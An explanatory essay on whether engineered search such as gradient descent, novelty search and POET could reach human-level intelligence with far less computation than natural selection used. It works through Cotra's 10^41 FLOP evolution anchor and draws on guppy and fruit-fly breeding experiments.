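# Why engineered search could be far more efficient than natural selection at producing intelligence

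## What is being compared, and in what units?

Natural selection, the process by which heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common, produced human intelligence over something like a billion years of animal life. Engineered search is any process by which people, or the machines they build, look for a working design. Engineers looking for intelligent designs today mostly train neural networks. Several philosophers and AI researchers have argued that engineered search needs far less computation than natural selection to reach comparable intelligence. Engineers can select for intelligence itself, calculate which small changes will improve a design, ignore survival and reproduction, plan ahead, and copy what humans already know.

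Forecasters had no direct measurement of how much computation it would take to build a machine as capable as a person. But natural selection had produced human intelligence once, so they could use the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of that evolution as a high guess. How far the true amount lies below that guess depends on how wasteful natural selection was and how much better engineers can do.

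### Two kinds of search

Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and differences that cause some variants to leave more offspring than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes that this causal link is essential, because variants can also reproduce at different rates by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. A variant's fitness is its expected number of offspring relative to that of other variants.

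Natural selection can be seen as a search over genomes. Each animal's life is one trial of one genome, and the score is the number of offspring. The offspring inherit only the genome, which is far too small to list the brain's connections. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the human genome at about 10^9 bits and the wiring of the human cortex at 10^15 bits or more. A genome must therefore hold rules for growing a brain, which then learns during the animal's life.

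Such compact rules can encode considerable ability. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small artificial network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, to generate the connections of a network roughly 300 times larger. The larger network recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any further training, compared with about 98% for an ordinary network after full training. The team searched for these rules with a gradient-based method, which is faster than natural selection, so the experiment gives no evidence of how quickly natural selection would find them.

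An artificial neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths, that determine what it does. If every unit connects to every other, the number of parameters is roughly the square of the number of units, so a network of a thousand units has about a million parameters (Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*). During training, a computer feeds the network an example, such as a photograph of a giraffe, and measures the error in the network's answer. It then calculates the gradient, which lists how a small change in each parameter would change the error, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this update is called gradient descent.

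The parameters correspond to the genome, the error to fitness with the sign reversed, and an update to a generation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both processes as one equation:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

θ stands for the parameters of a network or the average traits of a population, and Δθ for their change in one step. The term f is the slope of performance, or how much performance improves with a small change in each parameter. M rescales the step, b covers additional terms such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. In a population, f is the statistical slope of fitness against each trait, and M describes how much the traits vary and vary together, so selection cannot change a trait that is the same in everyone. As the population narrows towards a single point, the statistical slopes become ordinary gradients.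 Biologists have long used an equation of this form, due to Russell Lande, which *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes as "literally gradient ascent". In Lande's equation, the change in the average trait equals genetic variation times the gradient of the logarithm of average fitness.

The two searches can still differ in efficiency. Frank presents the law as a way of dividing change into parts, with no empirical hypothesis attached, and the equation has no term for the resources each step uses. A population obtains its slope only because many variants live, breed and die, while a computer can calculate the slope from a single network.

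Natural selection also has a second search, learning, nested inside it. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that runs over generations and learning as an inner loop that runs within each life. Training a network from random parameters has to do what both loops do, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

The inner loop can make the outer one much easier, as Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed with a toy model. In the simplified form in the published version of Frank's paper, each individual inherits a string of 20 bits, and only one particular string earns any reward. A random string has about one chance in a million of matching it, and near misses earn nothing, so a small population will probably never find it. But suppose each individual also flips its bits at random for several rounds during its life, while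 still passing on the string it was born with. Individuals born closer to the target are then more likely to reach it, so selection can favor strings that are only partly right. The search needs far fewer trials, though each one takes more work.

### How Cotra reached 10^41

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is a rate per second. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the unit to estimate what it might cost to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. One of her six guesses, the evolution anchor, sets that cost equal to all the computation that nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans. She multiplied three rough numbers:

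1. **Time:** about 10^16 seconds. Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first ones to the origin of animals, some 600 million years ago.
2. **Population:** about 10^21 animals alive at any moment. This is roughly the number of nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, for which estimates run from 10^20 to 10^22.
3. **Rate:** about 10^4 FLOP/s per animal. The nematode *C. elegans* has some 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so this amounts to about one operation per synapse per second.

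The product is 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

Worms dominate Cotra's sum because tiny animals have probably been about as numerous as they are now throughout evolutionary history. A human population of seven billion is very recent. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, seven billion people come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, close to the nematodes' 10^25. Cotra put the computation in one human brain from birth to the age of 32 at 10^24 FLOP. On her figures, the outer loop took 10^17 times as much computation as a single run of the inner one.

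Cotra said that she had not investigated these inputs thoroughly, and an earlier estimate shows how much they could change. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom started from insects and estimated that 10^25 neurons are alive at a time. They calculated that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of that activity in one year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so their total runs from roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's total is towards the low end of that range. Much of the spread comes from how detailed the simulated neurons are. Cotra's rate works out at about 30 FLOP/s for each of the 302 neurons in *C. elegans*, whereas the extremely simple neuron models that Shulman and Bostrom mention need about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron and detailed ones need many millions.

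The 10^41 estimate covers only neural activity. It omits animals' bodies, the environment that tested them (which some critics think would take a lot of computation to simulate), the cellular signalling that preceded neurons, and the chemistry of DNA. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) suggests that living things together process more than 10^24 DNA letters per second. At one operation per letter, that would add only about a tenth to Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s, but simulating the chemistry would take far more operations. Cotra acknowledged that for the earliest animals, simulating DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She also saw ways to improve on natural selection, and left the anchor unchanged partly so that the omissions and improvements would offset each other.

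The anchor is also based on a single success. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere. If most planets with life never produce intelligence, the expected computation needed to produce it by evolution is greater than the amount used in the one run that succeeded.

### The discount

The discount is how many orders of magnitude less computation engineered search needs than natural selection did. If training transformative AI took 10^31 FLOP, the discount against Cotra's anchor of 10^41 FLOP would be ten orders of magnitude. The discount would be negative if training took more than 10^41 FLOP.

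A discount means little without its starting figure, because ten orders of magnitude off 10^41 and twenty off 10^51 both leave 10^31 as the training compute. The outcomes being compared also differ, since natural selection produced people and the forecasts are about transformative AI. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists the rough equivalence of the two among the anchor's assumptions. If an AI could transform the economy while lacking some human abilities, part of any measured discount would reflect an easier target.

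### Operations, trials and time

Calling one search more efficient than another may mean that it uses fewer arithmetic operations, needs fewer trials, or finishes sooner. These measures are related, since total operations equal the number of trials times the operations per trial, but a search can improve on one without improving on the others. For example, it can finish sooner by running on more processors, or need fewer trials by doing more computation in each.

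*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) compared the experience, arithmetic and time that two algorithms needed to learn 51 Atari video games. One was an evolutionary algorithm, which tries random variations of a network's parameters and shifts towards those that score well. The other was A3C, a gradient-based method that learns from rewards during play. Their results were comparable, with the evolutionary algorithm doing better on 23 games and worse on 28. It needed about three times as much experience, at 1 billion frames of play per game compared with A3C's 320 million. It still used about the same amount of arithmetic, because it skipped the computationally heavy step of calculating gradients through the network. It finished in about one hour instead of a day, because its trials ran in parallel on 720 processors with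 little need to communicate.

The team also taught a simulated humanoid to walk. The evolutionary algorithm took 11 hours on 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440. The running time fell 66-fold, while the total processor time rose slightly, from about 200 core-hours to 240.

Natural selection resembles the second set-up on a vast scale, with up to 10^21 trials under way at once and hundreds of millions of years to run them. The fact that an AI company can train a model in months is therefore almost no evidence about the discount, which concerns operations. Trials affect the discount only through the number of operations each one takes.

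### A cheaper rerun or a different method

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that are easily confused. The first is that engineers could rerun something like evolution on computers, breeding artificial creatures and keeping the cleverer ones, and could use far fewer resources than evolution did by cutting out waste. The second is that evolution's success as a blind process suggests that producing intelligence is not extremely hard, so engineers will manage it by some method, perhaps one quite unlike evolution.

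The two estimates need different evidence. The computation needed to rerun evolution depends on biology: how much selection fell on intelligence, how large the populations had to be, how noisy a signal the number of offspring was, and how rich an environment the creatures needed. Estimating the computation for a different method requires comparing learning algorithms and looking at how much computation existing AI systems took to train. Shulman and Bostrom concede that optimism about engineers' ingenuity needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. Ahuja and Schmidt caution that critics of the anchor do not explicitly distinguish the computation evolution took from the computation people would need to simulate it with modern tools.

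Rerunning evolution is one of the methods open to engineers, so if a rerun would work with little computation, the most efficient method needs no more than that. But finding another method that needs little computation doesn't show how much a rerun would need. Nor can we simply multiply the savings from the two arguments, because some savings apply to only one method. For example, cutting an oversized population reduces the computation needed for a rerun, but gradient descent on a single network has no population to cut.

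Engineers have these advantages:

- They can calculate gradients instead of waiting for random variants to succeed or fail.
- They can reward cognition directly and skip survival and reproduction.
- They can keep working on designs that would die in the wild, and plan several changes ahead.
- They can start from human knowledge, including recorded text and what neuroscience has learned about brains.

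Natural selection had others:

- It acted on huge populations, all tested in parallel.
- The physical world supplied a rich test environment at no computational cost.
- The search process itself improved, as lineages became better at producing useful variation.

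## How strongly did natural selection favour intelligence?

Most of the animals counted in Cotra's 10^41 FLOP estimate were under little pressure to become more intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom argue that only a small portion of all selection on Earth favoured intelligence. If so, engineers who reward intelligence alone could reach the same result with fewer trials. The size of the reduction depends on the selection pressure (how strongly differences in a trait change fitness) and on how fast brains improve when that pressure rises.

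### What selection acted on

Nematodes make up most of Cotra's total, and *C. elegans* lives for only a few weeks, so a worm that learns slightly better has little time to use what it learns. Human ancestors made up a tiny share. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under 10^7, with fewer than 10^18 of the world's 10^25 neurons. Ten million people at 10^15 FLOP/s each, over three million years (about 10^14 seconds), come to 10^36 FLOP, or one part in 100,000 of Cotra's total.

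Some of the other 99.999% was useful. Hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, started with ape-sized brains that had taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Selection on fish and early mammals had already improved vision, memory and the control of movement, which a machine with human abilities would also need.

Shulman and Bostrom list several reasons why natural selection was an inefficient way to produce intelligence:

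- Better brains use more energy and can take longer to mature, and these costs may outweigh the benefits of cleverer behaviour.
- Where animals tend to die young, learning has little time to pay off.
- Weak selection spreads each improvement slowly, which delays later improvements that depend on it.
- Much selection acts on unrelated traits, for example in the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
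- Mutations that reliably kill keep occurring, and natural selection makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.
- A population can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves.

They think engineers breeding artificial creatures could avoid all of these fairly easily, though they found no good basis for estimating the savings. Engineers can also run computers on electricity, so they don't have to reinvent the molecules that power cells. Cotra's 10^41 already leaves that chemistry out, so the saving is indirect. An animal's survival depends on its metabolism and immune system as well as its brain, so its number of offspring is a poor measure of its intelligence.

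A standard result in genetics is that selection moves a trait in proportion to the correlation between that trait and the number of offspring. If differences in cognition account for 1% of the variance in offspring numbers, the correlation is the square root of 1%, or 0.1. A breeder who chose parents purely for cognition, with the same overall variance in offspring numbers, would raise the correlation to 1 and make progress ten times as fast. If cognition accounted for only 0.01% of the variance, progress would be 100 times as fast. The speedup from selecting only for cognition is therefore the square root of the 100-fold or 10,000-fold speedup that these shares of the variance might suggest, before counting any limit on how many traits selection can improve at once.

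Ancient DNA gives some idea of what selection acted on in recent humans. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) searched the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years for genetic variants that became steadily more or less common. The variants with the clearest signs of selection contributed 5.7 times as much as comparable variants to blood, immune and inflammatory traits, but no more than comparable variants to psychiatric and nervous-system traits. This contrast probably overstates the difference in selection because, as the team explains, brain traits depend on so many variants of tiny effect that selection on any one of them is hard to detect.

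### What a better brain costs

Brain tissue needs more than 22 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle, according to the anthropologist Leslie Aiello in *Brains and guts in human evolution*. Yet mammals with large brains for their size do not have correspondingly high resting metabolic rates. To explain this, Aiello and Peter Wheeler suggested in 1995 that a richer diet let human ancestors manage with a smaller gut, and that the energy saved went to the brain. This is known as the expensive-tissue hypothesis. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* describes later searches for similar trade-offs between the brain and the liver, muscles or testes.

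Animals also cannot cut the energy supply to their brains when food runs short. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* argues that this helps explain why some species have smaller brains than expected from their social lives or habitats. Natural selection may work against a larger brain that is useful for most of the year if it makes the animal more likely to starve in the dry season.

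Larger brains use more resources, and larger artificial networks likewise take more operations to run and train. But engineers can keep a promising design that is slow and power-hungry, because they pay for the computing themselves. In animals, a larger brain has to lead to enough additional surviving offspring to make up for the resources it uses.

### Breeding guppies for larger brains

In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) discuss an experiment in which they bred guppies, small tropical fish, for large or small brains, selecting on brain size alone. They began with three separate stocks of 75 pairs, descended from wild fish caught in Trinidad. Weighing a brain meant killing the fish, so the team let each pair breed first. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes how the team then ranked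 the pairs by both parents' brain weight, corrected for body length, and used the offspring of the top and bottom quarters to found large-brained and small-brained lines.

*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that after two generations, relative brain size was 9% greater in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained ones. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* gives a gap of 13.6% in the fourth generation and about 12.5% in the fifth. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* puts the fifth-generation gap at 15.4%, with an 11.9% difference in the number of neurons. By either fifth-generation figure, the lines were separating more slowly than at the start. All three stocks had responded quickly and in the same direction, which suggests that selection was acting on standing variation, the genetic differences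 already present in the wild population.

Large-brained female fish did better than small-brained ones in a learning task. The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed whether this showed that larger brains meant better learning, and Kotrschal and colleagues defended their interpretation. In a later test with 96 females, researchers repeatedly switched which choice earned a reward, and brain size did not predict the learning strategies the fish used. Selecting for brain size may therefore be an inefficient way to select for cognition.

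National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* reported that the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained females survived better among predators, but large-brained males did not. In the wild, the benefits and drawbacks may have roughly balanced. If larger brains had been a clear advantage in Trinidad's streams, natural selection should already have used up much of the variation that the breeders found. Aiello told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and wanted to see similar experiments in mammals such as mice.

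### Fruit flies that evolved to learn faster

*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery 2003) reports an experiment closer to natural selection, in which nobody picked out the best learners. Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies lay eggs on either orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one jelly contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. For the next six hours, neither did. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the jelly that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which jelly to avoid left more offspring. The bitter jelly alternated between generations, which meant that an inborn preference for one fruit didn't help.

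Eight populations of 150 flies went through this treatment, and eight control populations were never exposed to quinine. From about generation 15, the treated flies clearly avoided the jelly that had been bitter. Mery estimated that by generation 23, better learning gave them a 15% fitness advantage over the controls under these conditions. This took fewer than 3,500 adult flies per population and less than a year.

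In later generations, the evolved flies learned to avoid a jelly after 45 minutes of exposure to quinine, whereas the controls needed 135 or 225 minutes, depending on the fruit. The evolved flies still avoided it three hours later, while the controls had forgotten within two hours. The evolved flies also learned faster with apple and tomato jelly, which their ancestors had never encountered. With long enough training, the controls caught up, so selection had made the flies learn faster and remember longer but left their strongest response about the same.

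Natural selection can evidently improve learning fast when better learning helps animals survive and reproduce, yet most animals learn only moderately well. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* sets out three possible explanations: selection does not consistently favour better learning, populations lack the kind of genetic variation that selection can act on, or the disadvantages of better learning outweigh its benefits.

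Several fly experiments suggest that better learning has drawbacks. Mery found that the larvae of the better learners competed less well, and that flies faced with a learning task every day laid fewer eggs. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies from long-lived lines learned almost 40% less well early in life. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, suggests that such trade-offs may be one reason why flies still have the potential to evolve better learning. The drawbacks are not always large, however. *What are the costs of learning?* found no loss of lifespan, fertility or body fat in parasitoid wasps bred for fast learning. The only sign of a disadvantage was that their learning ability slowly declined once the breeding stopped.

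### Guppies and human ancestors compared

Hominin brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. At 25 years per generation, that is 120,000 generations. The average proportional growth per generation is the natural logarithm of 3 divided by the number of generations:

ln 3 / 120,000 ≈ 1.1 / 120,000 ≈ 9 × 10^-6

Brains thus grew by about 0.001 percent per generation. Some researchers spread the growth over four million years, which gives 0.0007 percent per generation.

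Relative brain size in the two guppy lines diverged by 9% in two generations. If the large-brained and small-brained lines contributed equally, each changed by about 2.2% per generation, roughly 2,400 times the hominin rate. The average rate over five generations, using the larger estimate of the final gap, was about 1,600 times the hominin rate. These ratios slightly understate the difference, because the guppy figures are corrected for body size, while the hominin rate includes brain growth that accompanied larger bodies.

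Very little selection is enough to produce the average rate of hominin brain growth. Suppose that brain size has a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, and that half of this variation is heritable. Average growth of 10^-5 per generation is one ten-thousandth of a standard deviation. Selection could produce it if the person with the smallest brain in every 20,000 had no children and everyone else had equal numbers. But this is only the net pressure. A larger brain may have had large benefits and drawbacks almost as large, or bouts of fast growth may have alternated with long periods of no change. In the first case, engineers who removed the drawbacks would gain a lot, because the pressure towards larger brains was already strong.

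Progress slowed during the breeding experiments, so a ratio in the thousands does not mean that breeders could produce a human brain in a thousandth of the generations. At its initial rate, a guppy line would triple its brain size in about 50 generations, but the gap was already growing half as fast in the third and fourth generations as in the first two. Most of the flies' improvement came within 20 generations, and they responded no better to training at generation 46 than at generation 23. Mery attributes the flies' slowdown to a loss of genetic variation, although an accidental insecticide poisoning had also shrunk some populations and interrupted the selection. Once the existing genetic variation runs out, further progress depends on new mutations.

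Rates measured over short periods also tend to be higher because evolution often reverses. In the ancient DNA that Akbari and colleagues studied, a variant of the immune gene *TYK2* rose from about 0% to 9% of the population between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. It gained 1.5 percentage points per thousand years during the rise, but only a third of a point per thousand years over the whole 9,000 years. A five-generation breeding experiment includes almost none of the reversals that lower a three-million-year average.

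The guppy ratio therefore suggests that stronger selection for size would reduce the number of generations needed by at most about three orders of magnitude, and the long-run reduction could be much smaller. The ratio also doesn't measure how many animals each generation needs or how much computation it takes to test each animal.

### Was selection stronger in the human lineage?

Many researchers think that selection on hominin cognition was strong. *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance* summarises the usual reasons: larger brains allowed more complex social strategies, more effective ways of getting food and new solutions to ecological problems, all of which may have improved survival and reproduction. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which gives this view some support, because the brain would be unlikely to triple in size unless that brought large benefits.

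The ancient-DNA study by Akbari and colleagues offers some recent evidence. They combined the variants that predict intelligence-test scores today into a single genetic predictor. Its average rose by 0.74 standard deviations over the past 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. The predictor for years of schooling rose by 0.63. The schooling result held up when the team used variant effects measured in East Asia, so population mixing in Europe is unlikely to have produced it.

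It is much less clear what selection was acting on. There are no intelligence test scores from most of that period, and the predictors come from people in modern industrial societies. Many of the same variants reduce traits linked to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have been acting partly on metabolism. The predictor of brain volume showed no sign of selection. In Iceland over the past century, selection has even lowered the genetic predictor of schooling.

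If the rise does reflect selection for cognition, its pace was roughly 0.002 standard deviations per generation, about 20 times the average for hominin brain size under the assumptions above. That pace cannot have been typical of the whole lineage, because three million years of it would add more than 200 standard deviations. Akbari and colleagues make a similar point about the hundreds of individual variants they found under selection. If selection had been that widespread and steady for tens of thousands of years, human populations today would differ completely at many more places in the genome than they do. Akbari and colleagues suggest that selection pressures shifted over time, and that farming and later changes in ways of life may have made selection unusually intense.

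A recent model suggests that hominin brains could have grown without selection directly favouring larger ones. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) simulated how hominins divide energy between brain, body and reproductive tissue as they grow up. Starting from roughly the brain and body sizes of australopithecines, which were early, small-brained hominins, the model reproduced those of seven hominin species. Selection in the model acted directly on the number of ovarian follicles, the structures that hold and release eggs. Brains evolved to be larger because the genetic variants that increased the number of mature follicles also tended to enlarge the brain. A demanding environment, and apparently culture, produced this link during development.

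In a follow-up, *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) compared the model's predictions with data on six hominin species and found that it matched many, but not all, aspects of their evolution and development. They caution that confirming the by-product explanation would at least require comparing it with models that include selection for cognition. The result also concerns only brain size, so selection could still have favoured better wiring.

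These two accounts imply different discounts. If social life and foraging strongly rewarded cognition, hominin evolution already resembled what an engineer would do, and rewarding cognition directly would save less over that period. If larger brains were a by-product of selection on fertility, almost none of the selection was for brain size, which leaves more room for improvement. But an engineer who removed reproduction would also remove what drove brain growth in the model, and would need to reward brain size or ability directly.

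Even if we knew exactly how strongly selection favoured intelligence in hominins, we would still know little about how far below 10^41 FLOP an engineered search could go, because hominin brains account for only about 10^36 FLOP of that total. Most of any saving has to come from the preceding hundreds of millions of years, when selection on small animals produced the eyes, nerves and basic brain structures that hominins inherited.

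## Does aiming at intelligence directly work better?

Natural selection favoured intelligence only weakly, but an engineer can score every candidate on intelligence itself, or at least on tests meant to measure it. Selecting purely for cognition might speed up progress 10- to 100-fold, by the simple formula in the previous section. This assumes that each small gain in cognition can be followed by another. Critics of explicit objectives argue that this is often untrue on hard problems, and that a search can do better when it doesn't select for its goal.

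### What an objective gives a designer

Even when intelligence helps animals reproduce, the number of offspring is a noisy measure of it. Suppose that animals leave two surviving offspring on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 from luck alone, and that a slightly cleverer variant leaves 2.02. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) would take about 40,000 animals of each type.

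Suppose an engineer gives one animal of each kind a long test, on which the ordinary variant gets 50% of the questions right and the cleverer one 51%. The engineer would need about 20,000 questions per animal to tell them apart with the same confidence. At ten seconds per question, testing each animal would take a little over two days. Animals with the same genes also differ in upbringing, so a real comparison would need several of each, but far fewer than 40,000.

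Engineers can also keep disease and bad weather out of the test, and start with easy questions and make them harder as the candidates improve. They can stop a trial once the result is clear, whereas a clumsy animal may live for years before its clumsiness leaves it with fewer offspring. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) taught simulated two-legged walkers to cross obstacle courses, and ended each trial as soon as the walker fell over.

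### When the score points the wrong way

These advantages help only if a higher score brings the search closer to its goal. Woolley (2012) argues that the intermediate steps towards an objective often do not resemble it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. You escape by pushing your fingers further in, so a search that rewarded pulling them apart would never find the solution. They call a problem deceptive if following the score is unlikely to lead to the goal. They argue that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to design a score that rewards the right intermediate steps.

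Intelligence could well be deceptive in this sense. Every animal alive 600 million years ago would have scored zero on a reasoning test, so selecting on that score could not have picked out the lineages with the most promising nerves or bodies. Some of the selection that Shulman and Bostrom count as inefficient, because it acted on other traits, may have produced stepping stones that a direct search would miss. In González-Forero's model of hominin evolution, for example, brains became larger because of selection on the ovaries.

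### Rewarding novelty instead

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, called novelty search, rewards candidates for doing something new. It repeats four steps:

1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, these could be the coordinates of the place where it ends up.
2. Compare this behaviour with those of the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. The novelty score is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours: novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k.
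3. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
4. Breed the next generation from the candidates with the highest scores.

The program checks whether any candidate has reached the goal only so that it can stop. Novelty search also differs from trying every possible network. Thousands of different networks drive the robot into the same wall, but once the archive contains that behaviour, networks that repeat it score low and those that get the robot past the wall score higher.

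Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots controlled by small neural networks. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line, another rewarded them for finishing somewhere new, and a third assigned scores at random. All three used the same evolutionary algorithm. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, so robots had to move away from the goal before they could reach it.

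| Maze | Runs solved, rewarding closeness | Runs solved, rewarding novelty | Runs solved, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the objective-driven search about 56,000. In the hard maze, unsuccessful runs stopped at 250,000 trials. If we count the trials from those runs, the objective-driven search used more than 3 million trials per solution, roughly 75 times as many as novelty search, which used about 42,000.

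Novelty search did badly without the outer walls, because robots could keep finding new places in the empty space outside. In the enclosed maze, it still worked when 400 numbers described each robot's route, so a large behaviour space wasn't a problem by itself. But the method's success depends on which behaviours the designer counts as different. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

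The objective-driven search failed because straight-line distance was a misleading score. Distance along the corridors would have led the robots steadily to the goal. But calculating that distance requires a map of the maze, and nobody has a comparable map of the route to intelligence.

### Tasks that develop with the learner

POET, the system that Wang and colleagues built, keeps explicit scores but changes the tasks as the learners improve. It starts with one neural network that controls a walker on flat ground, and then repeats three steps:

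1. It makes altered copies of the existing courses, with wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on each other's courses, and replaces any walker that a newcomer outperforms.

Wang and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch on hard courses that POET had created and solved, using the evolutionary algorithm POET uses for training. On one course with gaps, one with rough ground and one with stumps, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the pass mark of 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because they lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still.

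The team also tried a curriculum, a single sequence of courses that became steadily harder until it reached the target. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but failed on the harder ones. The curriculum may have failed because it lacked POET's exchanges of walkers between courses. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch, and more training did not change its gait. A copy of it on a course with stumps had to learn to stand up and jump. When POET moved that copy back to flat ground, it went on to score 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker. Without these exchanges, POET solved none of the hardest courses.

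The design of these comparisons favours POET. The targets were courses that it had already solved, and it cannot guarantee reaching a course that somebody else chooses. The curriculum was also given only as much computing as POET used to train the successful line of ancestors. This left out POET's other branches, although up to 20 courses were active at a time and nobody could know in advance which would teach a useful skill. POET trains every walker on an explicit score, so its success is evidence against relying on one fixed objective, but not against objectives in general.

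### The same picture from two different networks

Even a search that reaches its objective may produce a network that is badly organised inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites from sets of 15. A small neural network drew each image by turning the coordinates of every pixel into a colour. Visitors had no set target, but one line of images led to a skull. The team then used gradient descent to train a second network to draw that skull. This network had the same layout but started from random weights, and its image looked identical.

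The two networks were very different inside. Their only inputs are coordinates, so each neuron's activity across the picture can be shown as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the images are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one connection in the Picbreeder network could widen the skull's mouth or make the skull wink, whereas doing so in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's organisation unified and factored, and the trained network's fractured and entangled.

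They think the order of discovery explains much of the difference. Picbreeder's visitors came across symmetry long before any image looked like a skull, and the later images inherited it. Gradient descent had the skull as its target from the start and learned its two sides separately. The fixed target may matter more than the training algorithm, since Woolley and Stanley had earlier found that Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm also produced bloated networks when they gave it finished Picbreeder images as targets.

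Human taste is another possible explanation. People like symmetry, so Picbreeder's visitors may have favoured well-organised networks where a blind search would not. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) replaced the visitors with AI models that can interpret images, and these also found novel pictures. But such models learn from human data, so they may have picked up human taste too.

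Poor organisation could make later learning harder. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained small networks on part of what they had learned, then tested them on the rest. The well-organised networks forgot much less, as long as the changes fitted their existing structure.

### Does this apply to large models?

The evidence from language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had a separate method for each. GPT-4 added up both correctly. It may have learned one general method, or it may have seen enough examples to cover more cases. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which changes to a prompt that kept its meaning reduced GPT-5's success at following instructions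 by 18.3%. It also cites studies that found orderly internal structures in language models for counting, colours and days of the week.

Experiments on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, suggest that ordinary training can lead a network to represent different parts of a process separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows mathematically how a network can store predictions about independent parts of a process without mixing them. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a simple readout of a trained transformer recovered its separate beliefs about two interacting agents, explaining at least 99.8% of the variation. The figure was already at least 83% before training, so training accounts for only part of this result.

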